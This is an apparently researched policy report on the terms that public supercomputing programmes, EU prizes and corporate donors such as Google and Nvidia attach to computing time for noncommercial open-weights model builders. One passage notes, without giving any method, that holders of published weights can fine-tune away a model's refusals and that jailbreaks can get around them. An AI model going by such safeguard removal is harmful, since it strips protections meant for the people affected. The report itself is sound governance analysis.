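# Conditions on Compute Grants and Philanthropic Funding for Noncommercial Open AI Models

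## Noncommercial open models and the pledges that do not cover them

Some universities, nonprofits and publicly funded groups train AI models and publish them for anyone to download, without selling them as their main business. These noncommercial open model builders seldom own enough hardware, so a public supercomputing centre, a foundation or a cloud company gives them time on its machines under an agreement, signed before the work starts, about how they will use it. Large commercial developers have publicly promised to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, but hardly any noncommercial builders have done so. The agreements over computing time could therefore serve the same purpose as those promises. How well they would serve it depends on how noncommercial groups build their models and on what the promises contain.

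### What training consumes and what the builder publishes

A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, using billions of stored numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The builder feeds in text, compares the model's predictions with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Builders count the text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training takes a great deal of simple arithmetic, which runs on GPUs, the processors that do most AI work.

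The Swiss model Apertus shows how much compute a noncommercial open model can require. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Apertus* (2025) that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs at once. Compute is usually measured in GPU hours, each being one processor used for one hour, so 4,096 GPUs use about 98,000 GPU hours a day. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind the model, has access to more than 20 million GPU hours a year, according to *A language model built for the public good*, published by EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

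A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or it can publish them. If the weights are published, the model is called an open-weights model, and users can download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Cyron and Jitsev point out in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models* that a model's behavior depends largely on its training data and methods, which are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out from the weights alone.

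A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. Most models called open don't meet this standard, and their publishers often disclose little about the data beyond the token count, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain. The Apertus team released the training code, the intermediate versions saved during training and the evaluation suites. For the data, it published scripts that others can use to rebuild the training set. These scripts are listed on the model's information page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*.

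With either kind of openness, anyone who holds the weights can train the model further and remove the refusals that the builder put in. Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat this as unavoidable. They filtered toxic and personal material out of the training data but did not try to harden the released model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Anyone who deploys the model has to add that protection.

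### Who the builders are

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the fully open OLMo models. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and later became a nonprofit institute. Its members released GPT-J in 2021, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues date the growth of the open ecosystem from that model.

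Apertus is a national academic project. EPFL, its sister institute ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built it, released it in September 2025 and brought out version 1.5 in the summer of 2026. It has passed four million downloads, though weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness, as Ibrahim (2026) found in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

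OpenEuroLLM is an EU-funded consortium of several companies and a dozen universities and research organisations, including Charles University in Prague and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. According to its project page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, it aims to build a family of "truly open" models for the EU's official languages and others. The partners take "truly open" to cover data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics.

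### The pledges and who signed them

A pledge is a voluntary public commitment by a developer, who loses no resources by breaking it. The best-known example in AI safety is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, that would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model become intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation suffices, according to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

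Sixteen organisations signed at first, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. None of the four builders above is among them. The closest to an exception is the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research body in Abu Dhabi that publishes the open-weights Falcon models, although the UK government (2024) described all the signatories as "global AI tech companies". An undated list by the evaluation nonprofit METR, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the institute among six signatories with no published safety framework. METR's companion page, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts twelve developers that did publish one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly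 independent audits or clear decision authority. A funder who wanted to match the pledges would therefore not need very strict conditions.

Even if EPFL or Ai2 signed, that might change nothing, because the Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Apertus is well short of that. The exclusion is defensible on present evidence, because the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and information already make possible. A model that trails other freely available models probably adds little.

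This gap in the pledges matters for two reasons. First, a model's general capability is a poor guide to some of the harms it could cause. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that such a model could be used for propaganda in languages that other models handle badly. They tested for this by hand, along with chemical, biological and nuclear topics, and found nothing that in their view warranted delaying the release. Many builders do less, but the project chose the tests and judged the results itself. Second, some researchers want public projects to build more capable models. Cyron and Jitsev, who both work at publicly funded German research centres, want Europe to build open models at the frontier. A public project that succeeded would have the kind of model the Seoul text describes.

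The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary pledge. The AI Act binds providers whether or not they sign, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the safety chapter probably would not apply to it either.

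About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) now lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which accepted only the safety chapter. Ai2, EleutherAI, the Swiss project and OpenEuroLLM are not on the list. Aleph Alpha, a German company and OpenEuroLLM partner, signed for itself. LINAGORA and Pleias, two French companies that publish open models, also signed, which suggests that openness itself does not prevent companies from signing.

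Developers that have not signed a pledge still have legal duties. The Act already requires them to publish a summary of a model's training content, and the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) has done so for Apertus 1.5. Although the Act exempts open-source models from some of its other requirements, the gap lies in testing for dangerous capabilities and in the decision to release, rather than in documentation.

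One pledge, made at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, does include a noncommercial builder. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) lists among the participants BharatGen, a government-funded model-building project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Neither commitment addresses dangerous capabilities. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute that risks from child safety to loss of control were discussed informally but left out of the official outcome.

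### Why pledges suit these builders badly

Apertus has no obvious signatory for the Seoul text. The Apertus report lists a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors from nine institutions. Researchers leave when their degrees or contracts end, and volunteers can leave whenever they like. A company, by contrast, has a board and a chief executive whose successors inherit its promises. The project's name also varies. The technical report appears under "Project Apertus", the model page under the Swiss AI Initiative, and the legal summary under the Swiss National AI Institute. The Seoul text also relies on each signatory's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered, which is awkward to apply to a consortium with partners in Prague, Oslo and Barcelona.

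Much of what companies promise also assumes that they run the model as a service. If a problem turns up after launch, a company that hosts its own model can restrict it or switch it off, and customers may leave if it does not. A builder that has published weights can do neither, because the copies are on other people's machines. Its one real decision comes before release. The same applies to companies that publish weights, such as Mistral AI, so the difficulty comes more from publishing the weights than from the lack of profit. The noncommercial builder differs only in having no paid product whose customers could put pressure on it.

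Following the Seoul text also takes work. A signatory sets thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, monitors how close its models come to them, assigns responsibilities and keeps reviewing its own governance. Six of the twenty signatories had published no framework when METR drew up its list, and some of those six are well-funded companies. A university team has fewer people to spare, although Apertus, whose advisers include two from a law firm, shows that such a team can manage legal paperwork when it has to.

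Pledges to withhold models suit public research groups poorly, mainly because these groups do their work in order to publish it. A company that withholds a model gives up some revenue but keeps its secrets, which it may have wanted to do anyway. A public research group that withheld its weights would give up the result that justifies its funding. Imanol Schlag, who leads the Apertus effort at ETH Zurich, told EPFL's news service that fully open models are necessary for research into the risks of AI as well as its opportunities, so in his view withholding weights would also mean giving up some safety research.

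### The agreement that builders do sign

A builder that signs no pledge still accepts terms when it takes a compute grant, in which a public programme or a donor awards free computing time for a stated project and period. Thomas Schulthess, the director of the Swiss supercomputing centre, said that training the Swiss model was "only possible because of our strategic investment in Alps", the centre's supercomputer. Unlike a pledge, a compute grant requires an identifiable institution or person to accept terms before training begins, when the weights do not yet exist and the choice of data is still open, and it lets the giver withdraw something the builder needs. How much leverage this gives the giver depends on the builder's outside option, meaning the best computing resources it could get if it refused the award, and on whether the giver has any leverage left once the builder has used up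 the hours.

Funding conditions are the duties a recipient accepts in return for money or computing time, and two kinds matter here. An openness condition requires the recipient to publish results, code or weights. A safety condition aims to reduce harm from the model. It might require the recipient to filter the training data or test the model before release, which need not prevent the recipient from eventually publishing everything. But a safety condition can also be a release restriction, which limits when, to whom or under what licence the recipient may release the weights.

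Openness conditions can conflict with release restrictions. A grant might require the builder to release the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the Swiss project chose and which lets anyone use and modify the model. If a test then finds a dangerous capability, the builder would breach the agreement by withholding the weights. If the grant instead restricts release to vetted researchers, the builder cannot offer a fully open model, and outsiders cannot check it. A funder who wants both conditions must decide in advance which takes priority if a test finds a dangerous capability. The Seoul commitments do not help with drafting these terms, because they never oblige a company to publish its weights.

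## What public supercomputer programmes already require

A funder who wanted to add a safety condition to a compute grant would be amending existing terms. Public programmes in the United States and the European Union require recipients to publish and report certain things, and sometimes restrict what they may do with the results. Their published calls do not make awards conditional on testing the finished model. Programmes differ considerably in how much they require builders to release. In Switzerland, the institutions that run the supercomputer also built the model, so it is unclear who would impose a condition on whom.

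### Applying to the American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States free access to AI computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads it, started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Most of the federally funded machines are at universities, and companies contribute cloud time and access to their models. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft and IBM among the active cloud providers, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". It also lists EleutherAI, a noncommercial model builder, as a contributor of software.

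Universities, nonprofits and public agencies may apply to the NAIRR programme, and so may start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to the *NAIRR Program* page of ALCF, a federal supercomputing centre near Chicago. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible US organisation, although most of the machines are open to foreign citizens. Ai2 could therefore apply, but the Swiss project and OpenEuroLLM could not.

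*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains that applicants submit a description of at most three pages, which at least two reviewers read in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee with a representative of every resource provider then matches approved projects to machines and may reduce their hours. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposal from the corporate partners. Applicants receive a decision within three months, and the host centre needs another one to three weeks to set up access.

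Reviewers judge six things:

- fit with the programme's focus areas
- readiness and the prospect of early progress
- technical feasibility
- need for the resources
- the team's experience
- the estimate of hours

The review criteria do not include harm from whatever the project produces. Michael and Middelkoop's advice to applicants is mostly about arithmetic, because many applicants fail to connect the experiments they describe with the hours they request. A reviewer who keeps to these criteria can turn down a team for miscounting GPU hours, but none of the criteria covers how the team will test its model.

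The awards are also small by the standards of model training. An example request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent is for 50,000 GPU hours, which the Apertus team would have used in about half a day at its peak. The biggest pool of recent Nvidia processors on the 2026 list, at a university centre in Texas, has 608 processors. NAIRR's terms therefore probably apply to many projects that adapt existing models or train small ones, but to few that train a large model from scratch.

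### How NAIRR's priorities moved

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in early 2024, gave priority to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Its examples included testing and validating AI systems, making models easier to interpret, and reducing their vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Projects in health care, the environment and education could also receive computing time, but they had lower priority.

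This was a preference for research about safety, not a safety condition on the models produced. A team could win computing time by proposing to study adversarial attacks and then publish a model it had never tested for dangerous capabilities. A team that planned to build an ordinary language model and test it thoroughly would have had a weaker claim to that time because its research subject was not safety.

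The next call opened in May 2024 with a broader list of focus areas. ALCF lists eight general areas, including "Creating open-source foundation models for specific applications" (a foundation model is a large model that others adapt to particular tasks). Research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy became one of five specialised areas, alongside cancer treatment, manufacturing, climate, and farming and utilities. By September 2025 NAIRR had cut the whole list to six items, one of which was creating open-source tools, models, datasets and methods. The list no longer included the word "safety". The closest phrase was about improving "interpretability, security and trust", in an item that begins with scientific discovery. The list was the same in January 2026.

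The new priorities changed which projects receive computing time but added no duty for those that do. The lack of such a duty matters more now that the programme invites people to create open-source models, because its projects will more often produce a downloadable model. Previously, most favoured projects studied the weaknesses of models and usually produced a paper.

The duty to publish broadened over the same period. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot required that "all project results must be open and publishable" and expected teams to publish in the open literature or otherwise share their results publicly. A team that trained a model could plausibly comply by writing a paper about it. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* gives a later version of the rules, under which teams must also make all project products publicly available "to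 the extent possible". The version that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 reads "Research products must be made openly available." None of these texts mentions weights, but for a group that trains a model, the weights are the most obvious product.

The NAIRR Pilot's first call also made an exception for lead researchers who expected commercially valuable intellectual property, advising them to work directly with a provider that could accommodate it. It made no exception for researchers who wanted to hold back a model because a test had gone badly. The later phrase "to the extent possible" might cover such a case, but the rule does not define what counts as possible, so a cautious team would have to ask.

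### What a NAIRR recipient reports and what it risks

NAIRR requires little reporting. Under the first call, projects had six months to finish, and the lead researcher had to submit about two paragraphs after one month, another two after three months, and three pages at the end. According to Columbia University, projects now have twelve months, with updates due after one month and six months. NAIRR publishes the lead researcher's name and affiliation and the project's title and abstract on its website.

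The first call and the 2025 and 2026 guides for applicants attach no penalty to a missing report or an unpublished result. The penalties come from the centres that own the machines. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which hosts several NAIRR systems, warns that users who break its usage policies may have their access suspended or cancelled. ACCESS, an older NSF programme, allocates time on some of the same machines. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* makes the lead researcher responsible for the conduct of everyone on the project. The lead researcher must vet each member and ensure that none falls under a federal research security prohibition. A 2024 copy of the policy also limits allocations to education, training and "open research intended for publication".

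These rules mostly govern who uses a machine and how. A centre can stop a running job that breaks them. Publication happens later, often after the project has used its hours, when losing the account matters much less to the recipient.

Some hosts claim wider powers. NAIRR's guides list NERSC, a Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California, as an alternative for researchers who need other machines. A 2024 copy of NERSC's policy bars users from using its resources for any military or defence purpose and allows the centre to end access "for any reason" at its sole discretion. A host with that power would not need a new sanction to enforce a safety condition, but a builder might reasonably want the grounds for termination spelled out before committing a year's work to the machine.

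### The ethics review that the Task Force proposed

NAIRR's designers had planned something closer to a safety condition. In 2020 Congress ordered the creation of a task force, whose twelve members came in equal numbers from universities, government and private organisations. Its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), recommended an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members. With the board's help, the organisation running NAIRR would write and publish criteria for judging research proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. All users would complete training on these subjects before receiving access and renew it every year. The organisation would also set up procedures for reporting, ruling on and remedying violations of its ethics policies.

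The plan would have involved an ethics reviewer before any computing started, which the pilot's six criteria do not. But the review's scope was narrower than AI safety as the Seoul signatories understood it. The Task Force was concerned with personal data, discrimination and the rights of people affected by AI systems. The board was also to advise on "AI risks and blind spots", which could have included dangerous capabilities, but its role was purely advisory and it needed to meet just twice a year.

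The NAIRR Task Force was firmer on openness. It recommended that products developed with federal funds be open source, and that research products be free to all once they were reasonably mature and documented. It allowed exceptions for small businesses with certain federal grants and for protected data. As in the pilot's first call, the reasons for withholding something included commercial value and privacy but not danger to the public.

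NSF has since taken steps towards making the programme permanent on a smaller scale. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead a NAIRR Operations Center with its Texas counterpart, funded by a five-year, $35 million NSF award. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

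The award averages $7 million a year. The Task Force had estimated $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation that would run NAIRR, with ethics staff among its employees. The two bodies have different duties, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but NSF wanted a "lean" operation. In its solicitation, NSF required the center to set appropriate security requirements for users and resources while upholding openness and transparency. The milestones cover a project plan, performance metrics, a new website and the takeover of the pilot's functions, but not ethics review or the testing of models. NSF kept the option of forming an advisory board for the whole programme.

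The center must submit a plan for allocations and user support within twelve months of the award, by about September 2027. If NSF wanted reviewers to ask about pre-release testing, it could add the question to that plan with little extra work, since the application form and review process will be under revision anyway.

Congress has considered giving the programme a legal basis. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), as introduced, would have given NAIRR purposes that included advancing "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research and supporting the testing and evaluation of AI systems. A committee reported an amended version in December 2024, and the bill lapsed with that Congress a few weeks later. A statutory purpose like this guides the people who run a programme, but they would still have to make it a term of the award to bind a recipient.

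### EuroHPC's access terms

The EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its 2024 call for AI and data-intensive projects was open to companies, public bodies and research organisations in the EU and associated countries. The lead researcher needed an employment contract that ran for at least three months after the award ended. The final report was due within those three months, so the lead researcher would probably still be in post to write it.

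Staff checked each application's paperwork, and the centre that would host the project decided whether it was technically feasible. Two independent experts then scored the application from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality and efficiency of implementation. EuroHPC JU required at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total, so it rejected applications that scored 3 on all three. Applicants who met these thresholds received computing time in order of arrival until the hours ran out.

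Under the first come, first served rule, reviewers could enforce a safety requirement only as a threshold that every applicant must meet. A proposal that scores 14 has no advantage over one that scores 10 and arrived a day earlier, so a good testing plan would not move an applicant ahead of rivals, as it could under a ranking system.

Successful applicants accepted the award on an online platform. They had to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help with publicity material on request and submit a final report, which EuroHPC could publish one year after the award ended. The call's openness requirements were weaker than NAIRR's because it did not oblige teams to release their code, data or weights. A company or university could train a model on public machines, describe the results in a report and keep the model to itself.

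The applicant also promised "to not use the project results for military purposes". Most rules at computing centres cover what happens on the machine, but this one covers how the applicant uses the results afterwards, so it is a precedent for limiting what a builder does with a finished model. The promise binds only the applicant. A builder could publish its weights under a permissive licence and keep its promise even if a defence ministry downloaded them. To extend the limit to other users, the builder would need a licence that prohibits military use, and most definitions of open source rule out such a licence.

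The call's only explicit penalty was that EuroHPC JU might reject future proposals from "any member of the research group" if a team failed to submit its final report. A doctoral student could lose access because a professor had not filed the report, so everyone in the group has a reason to make sure it is submitted. The call included no penalty for breaking the military clause, perhaps because it is easier to notice a missing report than to find out how an organisation has used its results.

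Since 2025 EuroHPC has offered AI users access through its AI Factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with support services. Small companies can get up to 50,000 free GPU hours through a "Fast Lane" that promises approval within four working days, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* from LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Companies that need more apply for large-scale access, which has regular cut-off dates. Reviewers can check that an applicant qualifies within four days, but they could hardly assess a serious testing plan in that time.

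Universities and public bodies use a separate track, which remains open in late 2026. Awards last six months, the same three criteria apply, and computing time is again allocated first come, first served. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) focuses on "ethical" AI and on foundation models, including large language models. However, ethics is not one of the three criteria, so an expert with ethical doubts about a project would have to express them through a low mark for excellence or impact.

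The general duties have changed little. According to a summary from EuroHPC JU, users of the AI Factories commit to acknowledging the resources in their publications, contributing to dissemination events and submitting a report. The summary includes no general duty to publish a model. It also omits the military clause and the exclusion of a whole research group, but this is not evidence that EuroHPC has dropped either term, because each call's own documents contain the full conditions.

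### Two prizes with release terms

EuroHPC's ordinary awards are too small for a large model. The biggest fixed award in the 2024 call was 50,000 node hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy whose nodes hold four GPUs each. That is 200,000 GPU hours, or about what Apertus used in two days at its peak. The EU has run two competitions for larger projects, and openness was a condition of both.

The European Commission launched the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023 and received 94 proposals. The four winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo, to use within a year. All four were start-ups:

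- Lingua Custodia, from France, which processes financial language
- Unbabel, from Portugal, which combines machine and human translation
- Tilde, from Latvia, which specialises in Baltic and Slavic languages
- Textgain, from Belgium, which analyses hate speech

In return, LUMI reported, they were expected to release their models "under an open-source license for non-commercial use" or publish their research findings.

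The "or" lets the winner keep the model and publish a paper instead. The licence is also unusual, since open-source licences normally permit commercial use. Under the prize's version, the public could study the model while its maker kept the right to sell it. The EU was therefore willing to limit others' use of publicly supported weights to protect a company's revenue. The announcement had no terms on testing the models before release.

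In February 2026 the Commission followed with the far more ambitious Frontier AI Grand Challenge, inviting proposals for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the larger Apertus model. On 19 June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be open source, cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". There is no mention in the announcement of a safety test or of the option to publish only findings.

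The AI Act may already impose much of the safety condition that the prize lacks. By the rule of thumb used for Apertus, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Training EUROPA's model on as many tokens as Apertus would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. This estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them, and such a design could stay below the threshold. If the model does cross it, the Act requires its provider to evaluate it and reduce systemic risks, and the exemption for open-source models does not apply. A safety condition in the prize would then partly duplicate the law. For a model the size of Apertus, which probably falls below the threshold, the same condition would add to what the law requires.

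Companies, rather than noncommercial builders of open models, won both competitions. The prizes are still good evidence of what a public funder asks for when its award is large enough to produce a model that people will use. Under the published terms of each competition, winners received computing time in exchange for full or partial openness.

### Switzerland, where the host is also a builder

The Swiss AI Initiative's yearly budget of more than 20 million GPU hours on Alps is at least two and a half times what the four winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge shared. The Apertus team could also get access more easily than a research group applying to NAIRR or EuroHPC, because it was working with colleagues instead of strangers. ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the initiative, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs Alps, is a unit of ETH Zurich.

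The resulting model is more open than the American or European terms would have required. NAIRR's rule on research products might have covered most of what the team published. A report, an acknowledgement and some help with dissemination would have satisfied EuroHPC's general duties. The Apache licence does not forbid military or commercial use. EU law required the summary of training content for Apertus 1.5 with or without a grant.

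The builders' own reasons are enough to explain this openness, since Schlag's case for fully open models would have led the team to the same result under any funder. A recipient gives up nothing by accepting a condition that requires what it already wants to do, so the condition's apparent success is little evidence of whether the recipient would accept a less welcome one.

Because the funder, host and builder overlap, a safety condition would be easy to introduce but hard to enforce. Introducing one would require no negotiation across a border or between institutions. ETH Zurich and EPFL could require every model trained on Alps to go through a given set of tests before release, and the centre's engineers, who know the project from the inside, would notice if the team skipped them. The Apertus team already tested its model by hand, so such a rule would formalise existing practice.

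The people enforcing the condition would have a stake in the release. If a test went badly, the centre would have to stop a project it had helped to build, and the people judging the result would answer to the same two institutes as the people who wanted to publish. The condition would be an internal policy, closer to a company's pledge than to a contract, because the party withholding the resource would also be the party losing it. For an independent check, someone outside the two institutes would have to make the decision. This could be the federal government, which finances both, or an outside evaluator whom they agreed in advance to obey.

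The American arrangement has a milder form of the same overlap. The San Diego and Texas centres will run NAIRR's Operations Center while hosting some of its machines. They do not train the models, so they have less to lose by refusing a project.

### Release and safety in the terms compared

The published terms seldom, if ever, require safety testing. They mention safety or ethics as a favoured research subject or in the description of a call. The Task Force's plan includes a safety or ethics review, but the pilot's criteria do not. Public programmes require release less consistently. NAIRR requires it, in increasingly broad language, and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge did too. The earlier prize let winners publish findings instead, and ordinary EuroHPC users must submit a report.

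Because of this difference, adding a safety condition would take more redrafting at NAIRR than at EuroHPC. EuroHPC could add a testing requirement to a call without contradicting the programme's general duties, because a builder that withheld a model after a bad result could still file its report. NAIRR would first have to write an exception into its openness rule. The table leaves out Switzerland, where the builders chose the known release terms themselves.

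| Programme | Openness conditions | Use limits | Safety conditions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, first call (2024) | Results "open and publishable" | Set by the host centre | None; safety research had priority | None in the call; host may end access |
| NAIRR pilot, 2025–2026 guides | Research products openly available | Set by the host centre | None among the review criteria | None in the guides; host may end access |
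| EuroHPC, 2024 AI call | Final report, which EuroHPC may publish; acknowledgement | No military use of results by the applicant | None | Missing report may bar the whole research group from future calls |
| EuroHPC AI Factories, general duties | Acknowledgement, dissemination events, report | Set by each call | None in the general duties; science call favours "ethical" AI | Set by each call |
| Large AI Grand Challenge (2023–2024) | Release for non-commercial use, or publication of findings | Non-commercial licence for those who download the model | None announced | None announced |
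| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Open-source model | None announced | None announced; AI Act duties may apply | None announced |

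## What foundations and cloud-credit donors require

Private support for noncommercial model builders takes four main forms, which differ in how much the donor can see of how the support is used. A foundation that gives cash usually negotiates a grant agreement and relies on the builder's reports. A cloud company that gives credits, which pay for time on its machines, tends to use standard terms that applicants accept without negotiation, and it can see directly how many hours an account has used. A hardware maker that donates processors can't track use this way once they are running elsewhere. In a matched award, a public agency and a private donor each fund part of one project, and each may have its own contract with the builder.

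### Google's free processors

Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and lends some to researchers for free. Its *TPU Research Cloud* describes a pool of more than 1,000 devices. Anyone may express interest, and an approved applicant can start within minutes of accepting the invitation, according to Google's *FAQ*. The free allowance is temporary, and participants pay for data storage and the small ordinary machines that control the TPUs.

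In return, Google expects participants to share their research through peer-reviewed papers, open-source code, blog posts "or other means". This openness condition is weak, since a team could meet it by writing a blog post about a model without releasing the weights. Participants should also send detailed feedback on the programme and the hardware, accept Google's terms and conditions, and agree to follow the Google AI Principles, the company's statement of how it develops AI, in their research.

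The duty to follow the AI Principles comes closer to a safety condition than anything in the public programmes' general terms, but it is hard to apply to a university team. Google wrote the principles for a company with products and staff to review them. They don't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The duty also covers how participants conduct their research, which may or may not include the decision to publish weights. Google can also change the principles at any time. In February 2025 it removed a list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons, so the same programme requirement now refers to different commitments.

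Google's requirements include no publishing deadline, reporting form or penalty. Google hardly needs a penalty while the project is running, because it can let the free allowance lapse. After training ends, it can refuse the team's next application, but that matters only if the team plans to apply again.

EleutherAI was still a group of volunteers when it trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on TPUs from the programme. A public programme that required an eligible institution would have rejected it, but Google was willing to deal with individuals. Google Research's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, which announced the programme under its original name in 2017, offered access to "selected individuals" and asked them to publish openly and give feedback. The launch terms did not include the AI Principles, which Google had not yet written.

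A blog post about GPT-J would have met Google's launch terms. EleutherAI published the weights because it wanted an open alternative to the large language models that companies kept private, so GPT-J's openness is weak evidence of how much influence Google's request had. EleutherAI trained its next large model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on GPUs from the cloud company CoreWeave. Google's conditions covered only work done under its award, so they did not apply to that model.

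### Nvidia's academic grants

Nvidia gives away both cloud time and hardware. Nvidia (2026) offers up to 30,000 processor-hours on its H100s, with no more than eight running at once. Eight processors running continuously would use that up in about 156 days, and Nvidia cancels any hours left after six months. The Apertus team, at its peak rate of use, would have used up the award in just over seven hours. Like most NAIRR awards, these grants suit teams that adapt an existing model or train a small one.

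Nvidia requires applicants to be full-time faculty at institutions that train doctoral students. Postdocs and graduate students can take part only through an eligible faculty member, and a nonprofit like EleutherAI cannot apply in its own name. The rule does give Nvidia a named professor who will probably still be at the same institution when the award ends.

Nvidia mostly expects recipients to acknowledge its support. According to Vanderbilt University's guide for applicants, recipients should make reasonable efforts to acknowledge Nvidia and describe how specific hardware and software contributed to the results. They must also report publications, talks, and releases of code and data through an online portal, and failure to do so "will influence future award selection". EuroHPC's 2024 call included a similar warning about missing final reports. Nvidia requires recipients to report releases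 but not to make any, so a recipient could report a paper and keep the model private.

Nvidia's published expectations for recipients do not include testing a model before release. These expectations are not the whole agreement, because recipients must also review separate terms and conditions. But Nvidia already collects the kind of information that a safety condition would need. In its *Proposal Template*, it asks applicants for a month-by-month timeline with milestones, planned publications and any open-source code, and asks whether the project's success depends on other grants. Nvidia could add a question about pre-release testing to that timeline without creating a new form.

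### What the donors gain

Donors write precise conditions when their own products are involved. A company gains future customers when professors train students on its software. CTTC, Vanderbilt's technology transfer centre, tells applicants for the Nvidia grants that their projects "must incorporate required NVIDIA technologies". IBM and Red Hat contributed software and models to the NAIRR pilot, and applicants had to explain how they would use at least one of them, according to the AI Alliance, the industry group that organised the contribution.

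Google's position is more complicated, because it both benefits from open models and competes with them. In 2025 it agreed to offer Ai2's models through its cloud platform (Fortune, 2025). Customers who run a free model there still pay Google for the machines, but they might otherwise have paid for Gemini, Google's own model. If Google required demanding safety tests in return for donated TPUs, an open builder could reasonably suspect it of trying to slow down a rival, even if the tests were sound. If it required no tests, critics could say it was buying goodwill and cloud customers cheaply. Google has so far avoided both complaints by asking for very little.

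Nvidia has less reason to restrict open models, because it sells processors to almost everyone and each organisation that downloads a model needs hardware to run it. It also builds open models and has made large investments in companies that publish weights. In July 2026 it signed an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. The letter was about law, and a company can oppose a legal restriction while accepting one in a contract. Still, Nvidia would be unlikely to propose a grant condition that might keep weights from being published.

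### Funders who pay for safety research

Some private donors support the safety of open models by funding research. These grants, like the NAIRR pilot's early preference for safety projects, place no safety condition on teams with other aims, such as building a language model for scientists.

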